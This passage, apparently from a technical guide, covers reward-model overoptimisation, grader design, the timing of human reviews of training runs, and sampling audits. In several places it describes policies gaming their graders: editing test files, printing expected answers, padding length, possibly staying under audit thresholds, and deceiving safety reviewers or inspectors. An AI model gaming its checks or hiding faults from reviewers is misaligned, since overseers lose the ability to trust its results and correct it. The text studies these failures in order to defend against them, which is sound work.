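| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
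| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b·log d, is zero, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b). For any values of a and b, the second distance is e, or about 2.72, times the first. In these experiments the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A loop that reaches its best policy at the end of the first day would therefore lose all its gains before the end of the third.

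Meanwhile the reward model's own score keeps rising, roughly in line with d, so a team that watches only this score will think training is going well. The team needs fresh human judgements of the policy's current outputs to see the peak. The curve is fairly flat near the top: in the table, the true reward is within about 10% of its maximum anywhere between d = 2 and d = 4, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little. But a team that never collects fresh judgements can end up with a policy worse than the one it started with.

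The exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that the formula also fits methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

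### Why the true reward falls

Noise in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall in true reward. If the model's errors were random, with the same bell-shaped spread as the true quality of the answers, half of every gain in its score would be real, so the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping.

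Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation, with a smaller b. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. The team in the running example reads 200 episodes a day, or 100 pairs, so it would need about twenty days to collect 2,000 comparisons. Surprisingly, a larger policy didn't overoptimise any more than a smaller one. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, although only two sizes were compared.

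Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the score to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

More recent work asks how much further a policy can safely go if people supply more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among answers of random quality with the help of M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

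σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the answers' true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K has passed the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Since the limit depends on the logarithm of M, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

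They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This is discouraging for a team that hopes to run a loop much longer by collecting more labels beforehand. However, the proof assumes that people choose the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good, so it doesn't cover a team that keeps labelling what the improved policy produces.

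### Fresh labels during training

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what such a team would gain. Suppose the team divides a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final reward is b·d·log k higher than after a single run. In the worked example, a single run to d = 7.39 ends with a true reward of zero. Four rounds of about 1.85 each add 1.28 apiece, or 5.12 in total. The estimate fails for very large k, because the formula isn't valid over very short distances.

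*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Paid workers talked to the best current policy and chose between pairs of its answers. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models and then new policies on the combined data. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they had the workers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

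The workers clearly preferred the resulting models. But the updated models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between answers from early models, from models that used a reward model to pick their best answers, and from the regularly updated models. The workers preferred the second policy, so labels seem to be more useful when they describe answers close to those the policy currently gives.

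Bai and colleagues also found a way to check for overoptimisation without new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. The two models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model it was trained against scored it higher than the other did. A widening gap is a good reason to pause training and investigate, but similar scores are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because two models trained on similar data can make the same errors.

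Some of their earlier policies were overoptimised and had learned to recommend therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. These answers scored well for harmlessness but weren't much use to anybody.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of organising the rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger gold model in place of people, and collected preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, a policy that moved more than about 200 nats from its start fell to negative true scores. After four rounds with a restart each time, policies at the same distance still had positive scores. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end in every setup they tried.

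The best arrangement kept all the old comparisons, added the new ones, and restarted the policy from its original version each time. Training the reward model on only the newest comparisons worked less well. On Atari, however, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough influence. Averaging the reward models from several rounds helped little at first, but it helped more when the models were larger.

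Continuing from the latest policy worked worst, even though restarting from the original policy throws away the last round's training. Once a continued policy had overoptimised for a second time, it failed to recover, even with a corrected reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation, which had made the policy's answers less varied and so left it with little to learn from.

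This also counts against the optimistic sum of 5.12. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round would continue from the last, so that the distances add up, but that arrangement did worst here. Bai and colleagues started a new policy in each round, as Wolf and colleagues did in their most successful runs. Frequent refreshing helps, but a team shouldn't count on those gains, and it should certainly keep its old copies of the policy.

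Collecting new labels doesn't fix errors in the labellers' own judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose behaviour that only looks right, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A reward model that predicted human judgement perfectly would have rewarded the hand. Gao and colleagues' gold model was correct by definition, so their curves don't reflect this kind of error.

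### Graders in 2025 and 2026

Much current training doesn't need a model of human preferences, because software can check whether a program passes its tests or a mathematics answer is right. Automatic tests cost little to run and are consistent, but nobody can write one that recognises a good short story or a sensible research plan. For tasks like these, developers increasingly use a language model as the grader. It may follow a rubric, which lists what to look for and how much each item counts, or a set of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Developers can also train it on an expert's assessments.

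Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared several of these graders on work that an expert can judge well but only in small amounts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert in each case. They measured the graders against the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments.

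A plain AI grader, a copy of the model in training given the expert's instructions, achieved 8% of that improvement on stories and 39% on plans. The policy began to overoptimise within a few hundred steps. Rubrics based on the expert's feedback raised the figure for stories to 35%, using about a fiftieth of the expert's assessments. On plans they also achieved about 35%, no better than the plain grader. Rewriting a rubric after the first round helped little. By then the policy often scored close to the maximum, so the grader's scores barely distinguished between its answers. Showing the grader a few of the expert's assessments as examples generally worked worse than a rubric.

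Training the grader on the expert's full written assessments was much more effective. On stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. On plans, it achieved all of the improvement with ten times fewer. When the researchers trained a grader only on the expert's scores, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. Training only on the written comments worked as well as training on both. Turing's complaint about teaching by reward and punishment alone seems to apply to teaching graders too.

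Even with these savings, the expert still has a lot of work to do. The rubric runs on stories used about 3,000 assessments, or fifteen days' work for a team that makes 200 a day. Much of that work went into choosing between versions of the grader and checking for overoptimisation, which took 100 assessments for every 50 training steps. The checks were worthwhile because Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and real experts may be less consistent than Claude.

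### How policies exploit their graders

A test covers a limited number of cases, so a policy can write code that handles only those cases. It can also tamper with the test. An AI grader judges text that the policy writes, so the policy may make its answers longer or repeat phrasing that has scored well. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages, at which point the expert's score dropped sharply. A policy can also satisfy every item in a rubric or list of principles and still produce poor work, because no list covers everything that matters.

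All of this can happen by trial and error, without understanding the grader. A capable policy could also work out what the grader is likely to reward and aim for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be able to do this, and they warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covers transcripts in which models reason about their graders and deceive safety reviews. Using the 2022 curves to decide how long a current model can train unsupervised is therefore risky.

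Developers can repair a grader when they discover a hack. They can also audit a sample of its verdicts with a better judge, or give human judges an AI critic to point out flaws. It is less clear how long repairs can keep up with policies that become more capable with every generation.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences and now heads the Alignment Research Center, discussed this in a podcast interview in November 2026. According to the interviewer's summary (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

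A few generations may not be very long. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. He wants companies to pause work on better frontier algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

The experiments give no reason to be more optimistic than he is. Wolf and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Ye and Benton all used a judge that was larger or stronger than the policy. They showed how to make a limited amount of good judgement cover more work, but their methods need someone who can still tell good work from bad. In Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence. People would then need to grade that research, which is much harder to test than a computer program.

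## When to review: spacing human checks over a long run

A team that corrects its reward model with fresh judgements has to decide when to make them. In the running example, the team could read all 200 episodes at the end of the day, after the policy has trained on a million, or it could read 25 every three hours. The second schedule cuts the review interval, the number of steps the loop takes between two human reviews, to 125,000 episodes. If a hack appears in one episode in 200 all day, the team has a 63% chance of catching it on either schedule. Reading every three hours may let the team catch it in the morning, before the loop spends the rest of the day reinforcing it. But each review interrupts somebody's work and may hold up the loop.

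### One review cycle

A review of a training run has four steps:

1. **Freeze.** The program saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the policy at that moment, together with the reward model and the settings of the training algorithm.
2. **Inspect.** The overseer reads recent episodes, tests the frozen copy and compares it with an earlier one.
3. **Correct or roll back.** If the overseer finds a fault, the team either repairs the current policy or returns to a checkpoint from before the fault.
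4. **Resume.** The loop starts again with the repaired score.

The loop can keep running while the overseer inspects a copy, but the team may have to discard what the loop did in the meantime.

Rolling back helps only if the team has a good checkpoint to return to. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps of a 40-step run. On average, the model had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the skill and none of the misalignment. If checkpoints are frequent, a team may therefore be able to roll back and lose very little of the skill.

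The team also has to find the right checkpoint. With 1,000 checkpoints, it can inspect the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat. This takes about ten inspections, provided the fault persists once it appears and an inspection reveals it.

The team also has to remove the cause, because if the policy can still edit the test file, it will probably learn to do so again. They should also discard any worked examples the faulty policy produced, since even a few hacks among them could bring the behaviour back, as in Khalifa's experiments.

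Finally, a rollback undoes only what is in the checkpoint. If an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong address, loading yesterday's weights won't retrieve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that AI agents can take wrong actions with costly or irreversible consequences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats such outside effects as a separate kind of failure, because restoring an agent's earlier state leaves them in place.

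Repairing the current policy is often quicker than rolling back, but it may be less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this result depended on superficial features of the training text. After the researchers evened out these features, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

### A model of when to review

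Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, work out where to place a fixed number of reviews. An AI agent produces a piece of work in T stages, such as the paragraphs of a report. A person who knows what the work should look like reviews it after K of those stages, s₁ to s_K. At each review the person inspects everything produced so far, and the agent revises it and carries on. The best schedule minimises

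J = (total expected squared error in the finished work) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_K),

where c(s) is the cost of a review after stage s. Luo and Ding make five assumptions:

1. Given what the agent knew at the last review, what the person wants from a later stage doesn't depend on what the agent has drafted since.
2. The expected error r stages after a review, ρ(r), depends only on r. It is the same whether the review came early or late, and the start of the work counts as a review.
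3. A review leaves a fixed fraction κ, between 0 and 1, of the error in each stage produced since the previous review.
4. The error ρ(r) increases with every stage the agent works alone.
5. A later review costs more, because there is more to inspect.

Let d₀ be the number of stages up to the first review, d₁ the number from there to the second, and so on. Luo and Ding prove that every optimal schedule satisfies

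d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_{K−1}.

The gaps between reviews therefore never get shorter. The theorem does not cover the d_K stages that the agent produces after the last review.

Any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one can be improved by swapping the two. Suppose a gap of six stages is followed by a gap of five. Swapping them leaves the total error unchanged, because the agent still works alone once for six stages and once for five. But the review between them now comes one stage earlier, when there is less to read.

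If the cost of a review didn't depend on its timing, the gaps leading up to each review in the best schedule would differ by at most one stage. If the cost rose steeply enough over the run, the best schedule would put all K reviews in the first K stages.

Later reviews take more work because the person rereads earlier stages. If the person read only the new stages each time, total reading would depend only on the timing of the last review, and nearly equal gaps would again be best. The team in the running example is closer to this case, since it reads 200 episodes whether the loop has run for a day or a month. Under the model, roughly regular reviews are best for such a team.

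### A worked example

Suppose the work has 12 stages and the person can review it twice. The error variance grows by 1 with each stage since the last review, so ρ(r) = r. A review leaves 20% of the error and carries a penalty of 0.1 for each stage inspected.

With reviews after stages 5 and 11, the first five stages keep an error of 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3.0. The next six keep 0.2 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 4.2, and the unreviewed last stage has an error of 1. The reviews themselves add 0.1 × (5 + 11) = 1.6, which brings the total to 9.8, and no other schedule has a lower total.

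| Reviews after stages | Error left in reviewed stages | Error in the tail | Review cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 11 | 7.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| 6 and 11 | 7.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 6 and 12 | 8.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 4 and 8 | 4.0 | 10 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| No reviews | 0 | 78 | 0 | 78 |

Putting the gaps in the right order saves only 0.1 here. The number of unreviewed stages at the end matters far more. Reviews after stages 4 and 8 divide the work evenly, but the four unreviewed stages that follow have more error than all the reviewed stages together.

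A final review after stage 12 isn't worthwhile in this model. The last stage keeps an error of 1.2 if it comes six stages after a review and is then reviewed itself, but only 1 if it comes straight after a review and is not checked. Luo and Ding still find a final review appealing in practice. Skipping one seems hard to justify when a model is about to go to users, because a fault missed at that point is no longer easy to undo.

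### Tests with AI reviewers

Luo and Ding compared five ways of spacing three reviews over ten stages, plus a schedule with no reviews. In one study, an AI agent wrote related-work sections for 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the other, it built ten web pages. AI models, rather than people, also served as reviewer and judge. The reviewer could compare the work with the real section or a design brief, and the judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

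| Reviews after stages | Writing: tokens read | Writing: quality | Web pages: cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

In the writing study, three reviews added about a point regardless of when they took place. The differences between schedules were no bigger than the statistical uncertainty (standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18). Timing mostly affected how much the reviewer had to read. Timing made more difference for the web pages, where the standard errors were 0.20 to 0.30. The review burden there is defined as the sum of the stage numbers, so later reviews automatically count as more burdensome.

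These results fit the theorem but hardly test it. Only the schedule with reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 has gaps that get shorter. Even the schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform has gaps of 2, 3 and 3. The experiments mainly show that waiting until stage 7 for the first review is wasteful.

The best web-page schedule also left four of the ten stages unreviewed, which would have been a bad mistake in the worked example. The model can reproduce this choice if reviews are expensive and remove only 30% of the error, but so small a reduction seems hard to reconcile with reviews that raised the average mark from 4.36 to 7.74.

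### When the loop learns what the reviewer misses

Luo and Ding's agent pursues the person's goal and makes mistakes because it has incomplete information about that goal. A reinforcement learning loop, by contrast, trains a policy to raise its score. If the reviews affect that score, through new labels or repaired tests, training favours faults that the reviewer overlooks. For example, a reviewer who penalises edited test files gets rid of policies that edit them openly, but a policy that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers may survive.

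The fraction of error that a review leaves then tends to rise instead of staying fixed, because the visible faults disappear and the hidden ones stay. The error also no longer depends only on the time since the last review, because a later policy is more capable and has had more practice at passing reviews. What the person wants may also change if the policy has become good at persuading people.

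When later reviews catch less, each one can safely cover less work, which can reverse the theorem's advice. Suppose the second review in the worked example leaves 50% of the error instead of 20%. The old schedule, with reviews after stages 5 and 11, now has a total loss of 16.1. The best schedule, with a loss of 13.1, has reviews after stages 8 and 11, so the first review covers eight stages and the second covers three.

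Reviewers may leave more than 20% even when nothing is working against them. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a record of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

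The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A training loop with 125,000 episodes between reviews goes unchecked for far longer, and the reviewer can't make up for that by paying closer attention.

### Reviews triggered by events

A team can also let events decide when to review. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called SPARQ, which asks for help when learning stalls. It tracks the change in performance, ΔJ, and sends a query if

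ΔJ < −ε, or performance hasn't improved for P steps.

Here ε is the smallest decline that counts, and P is the patience parameter. The method also has a fixed budget of queries and waits for a set time after each one to avoid repeated queries about the same problem.

They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube:

| When the system asked for help | Final success rate | Share of query budget used |
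|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of queries without lowering the success rate, but querying at random did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika think this is because the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. They expect SPARQ to do better than random querying on harder tasks, but they haven't tested this.

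A more basic weakness of this trigger for oversight is that a policy doesn't stall when it discovers a hack. By SPARQ's measure, Claude Mythos Preview's timing trick would have counted as excellent progress. A team worried about reward hacking should also review the run when it improves suddenly or shows signs such as the widening gap between two reward models that Bai and colleagues used.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FastHarness*, set the review interval from a record of past errors. Their system supervises a robot policy that acts in short bursts called chunks, each of up to 15 control steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the reviewer. For each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, the system counts the reviewed successes and failures and calculates a cautious estimate r of the success rate (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). With n reviewed outcomes, the interval in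 chunks is

I = 1 + ⌊19 × r² × min(6, n/2)⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Two successes and no failures give an r of only 0.34 and an interval of three chunks. After four successes, r is 0.51 and the interval is ten chunks. In practice a separate limit of 120 control steps, or eight full chunks, usually forces a review before then.

Until it has two reviewed outcomes, the system sends every chunk for review. After an error, it does so again until it has recorded three successes in a row. It also calls the reviewer when the scene looks unfamiliar or resembles one where something went wrong before, even if the robot has since recovered from that error. Finally, it picks 3% of the remaining decisions at random for review, which gives it some chance of catching problems its rules don't cover.

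Over repeated runs of four simulated tasks, the reviewer's token use fell by an average of 57%, and the time per attempt fell from 85.5 to 52.0 minutes. The reductions varied by task. Calls to the reviewer fell from 40 to about 13 per attempt when the robot built a tower, but only from 94 to 68 when it sorted objects.

The average success rate was 97%, compared with 80% for a system that reviewed every chunk. This comparison doesn't establish that fewer reviews made the robot better, which would be surprising. The 80% comes from another group's report with only five trials per task, whereas Lin and colleagues ran between nine and 20. In one attempt at folding clothes, the system carried out 20 reviews without detecting any fault, possibly because each step looked fine on its own, and the attempt still failed.

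The policy in these tests never changed, so its past record was a good guide to its future behaviour. A policy in training may have a clean record only because it hadn't yet learned to hack. The system has a setting that gives old outcomes less weight, but the researchers left it off. A training loop would need a similar setting, and probably a hard limit on the interval between human checks, however good the record looks.

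### Inspecting the model between changes

A policy that can recognise a review may behave well only while someone is watching. One proposal in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore combines amplification with intermittent oversight, inspecting the model itself at intervals.

A person inspects the model, working with copies of it from before the latest round of training. The person uses transparency tools, which reveal some of what happens inside a model, and adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make it misbehave. The person repeats the inspection whenever the amplified system that the model imitates changes, so the overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model has learned from.

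The model must not change too much between inspections, because its inspector relies on the earlier version and may not understand a much more capable successor. The inspector also has to catch deception as it begins, because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide the evidence. If a model needs r steps to go from harmless to able to fool its predecessor, the review interval has to be shorter than r steps, but the developer doesn't know r in advance.

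Hubinger acknowledges that a model might also become stronger than the targets it imitated by finding a more efficient way to do what they did. Even an inspector stronger than the model could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. He suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule deception out, such as myopia, where the model chooses each answer by a fixed standard and not by the answer's consequences. He also acknowledges that training could stall if the models are never transparent enough to pass inspection.

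One response is to train the model to pass the inspection. That would push it away from deception throughout training, instead of leaving the inspector to look for it afterwards. But Hubinger warns that the model might learn to satisfy the inspector without having the property the inspector is looking for.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) illustrates this risk with arithmetic. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because aligned and misaligned models that pass each make up 9% of all models tested. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and passing is easy to learn,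 the share of passing models that are aligned probably stays near 10%.

Throwing models away does not always help. If only 1% of training ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter pointed out that training ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one adds little. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers have to choose which ones to train on and which to hold in reserve.

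MacDermott's argument supports rolling back and changing the training method after a failed inspection. It gives less support to rolling back dozens of times and making small adjustments until the inspection passes, because this slowly optimises against the inspection.

### What current tools could supply

Hubinger's proposal depends on transparency tools that were still at an early stage in 2020. His earlier *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes these tools as giving developers a "mulligan", meaning that if the tools show a model has learned something dangerous, the developer can discard it and try again. Olah also hoped for model diffing, a systematic comparison of two models that would let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. He expected models to become easier to interpret up to about human level, and then harder as their concepts became alien to people.

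Some ways of comparing checkpoints now work well. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) introduces TRACE, which compares a new checkpoint with a trusted earlier one without running either model. It measures whether the weight changes look more like those from training a model to comply with harmful requests or those from training on harmless material. In one matched test, it ranked a harmful change above a harmless one about 99% of the time. But TRACE needs examples of the harm it is meant to detect, and the researchers tested it on models trained to copy worked examples. The results are therefore weak evidence that it would detect an unfamiliar hack that emerges during reinforcement learning.

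Finding an unknown fault is much harder. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden reward-model biases, and some failed even after tens of hours. In another test, auditors classified only one of five models correctly. The paper also cites an argument that researchers often test auditing tools on models with a single narrow change, which are unrealistically easy to catch.

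An alarm that went off just before a model became misaligned would be even more useful, because the team would know when to review. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for one and found no internal signal that reliably predicted the change. Some measurements occasionally jumped, but not consistently at the right time, and the model's internals drifted back and forth whether it was getting better or worse.

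Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and conclude that understanding of models has lagged behind their capabilities. They think it is unclear whether current tools are good enough to catch the failures that ordinary behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. These tools are therefore a poor basis for declaring a model safe, but they can still help decide when a person should review a run. A computer could run a check like TRACE on every checkpoint and call a person when the result looks suspicious, as long as the team doesn't also train the policy to pass the check.

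## What to review: sampling and targeted audits

When a check triggers a review, the team must choose which of the day's million episodes to read. That choice determines how rare a fault the team can find. An audit is a careful check by a more reliable and more expensive judge. It can correct the scores of the episodes it covers, so the choice of episodes can also change what the policy learns.

### What a random sample can reveal

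Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of all episodes. A random episode is free of it with probability 1 − p, so n readings all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To keep the chance of missing the fault down to q, the team needs about

n = ln(1/q)/p

readings. For 95% confidence, q is 0.05 and ln(1/q) is about 3. A fault in one episode in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 readings to find, or 150 days at 200 a day.

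By the same formula, if the team reads n episodes and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. If it reads 200 episodes in a day and finds no faults, the limit is 1.5%, so up to 15,000 of that day's million episodes could still be faulty.

This arithmetic assumes that the episodes are independent. *VeRA* (2026) describes an expert audit that found no errors in 209 new, automatically generated variants of mathematics problems. If the variants are independent, the error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 149 families, each with a shared program that computes the answers, so errors could cluster. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%. A training loop has the same problem when it makes many attempts at each task, because one badly written test can spoil every attempt at that task.

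The arithmetic also depends on the reader recognising the fault every time. A reader who recognises it half the time needs 60,000 readings, or 300 days. The value of p must also stay constant, which is unlikely in a policy that has trained for 150 days.

A team that knows where to look can read far fewer episodes. Suppose a simple program flags every episode that touched a test file, and that these make up 1% of episodes but contain half of the hacks. One in 200 flagged episodes then contains a hack, so 600 readings are enough, which takes three days. The remaining hacks may use a trick that the program doesn't check for, so the team should still read some episodes at random.

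### Why the training log is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a fixed automatic check supplies the score, reviewers can't in general detect hacks from the training log alone. Suppose two worlds use the same check, but every answer it accepts is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the check's verdicts, so both worlds produce the same log, and any alarm based only on that log must go off equally often in both. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the log can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. An audit takes more work than searching the log, but it helps because it brings in knowledge from outside the loop.

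One experiment trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits of a random quarter of the accepted answers to discourage wrong answers that passed the check, 95.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

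The task is artificial and the audits were never wrong, so these numbers probably overstate how well audits would work in practice. A simpler simulation in the same paper suggests that audits are most useful early in training. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness rose during training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### When cheating stops paying

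In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues apply this idea to trained models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026). They use "incentive" to mean a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that a model thinks about getting caught.

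Take a task that an honest attempt passes with probability h. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and a hack always passes the tests. An audit covers each attempt with probability p and changes a hack's score to −F. An honest attempt then scores h on average, while a hack scores (1 − p) − pF. Hacking is unprofitable if

p(1 + F) > 1 − h.

Audits deter hacking when a hack loses more on average through audits than it gains over honest work. On a hard task with h = 0.1, auditing one attempt in five requires a fine F above 3.5, and auditing 200 attempts per million requires a fine above 4,499.

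A large fine costs nothing to set, so it is tempting to audit rarely and punish severely. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this by training a small language model against a reward model and auditing some of its answers with two larger ones. An audited answer received the larger models' score, minus a fine if the smaller one had overrated it by too much. The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product at 1. AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before this training:

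| Share of answers audited | Fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. The researchers attribute this partly to noise, because a rare large fine produces extreme negative advantages, so a few fined answers dominate each update. The comparison suggests that a team can't make up for missing audits with bigger fines. It doesn't show that frequent, mild audits achieve more per check, since the 20% rate needs ten times as many checks as the 2% rate.

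Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only the answers that the reward model rated much higher than a second, unrelated reward model did. This produced the best result of any partial audit, 73.1%, but per audit it was about as efficient as random selection. As the policy changed, the rule selected 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, so the policy may have been learning to stay under it. The evidence is weak, because the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

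Random audits have no threshold for an agent to exploit, but they deter the agent only if it can't learn beforehand whether an audit is coming. *Blindfold* (2026) attributes this result to the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden.

Severe penalties for cheating can also lead the auditor to check less. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor is a second AI system that gains reward for catching errors and loses some for each audit and each false alarm. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the audit rate equals the gain from cheating divided by the drop in reward when caught. Doubling that drop therefore halves the audit rate without changing the share of honest work, which depends only on the auditor's own rewards. This equilibrium is generally unstable, so the researchers kept adjusting both sides' rewards during training, which reduced a coding model's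 false answers by up to 52%. Human auditors don't earn points for catching errors, but a team that finds nothing for months may well read less carefully.

### Making a partial audit stand in for a full one

A caught hack can also stand for the hacks that the audit missed. Let a be the score of a passing attempt and c the score that a hack ought to receive. If the audit covers each passing attempt with probability p, a caught hack receives a + (c − a)/p. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, a hack's score is

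(1 − p)·a + p·[a + (c − a)/p] = c,

exactly what it would receive if the team audited everything. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting.

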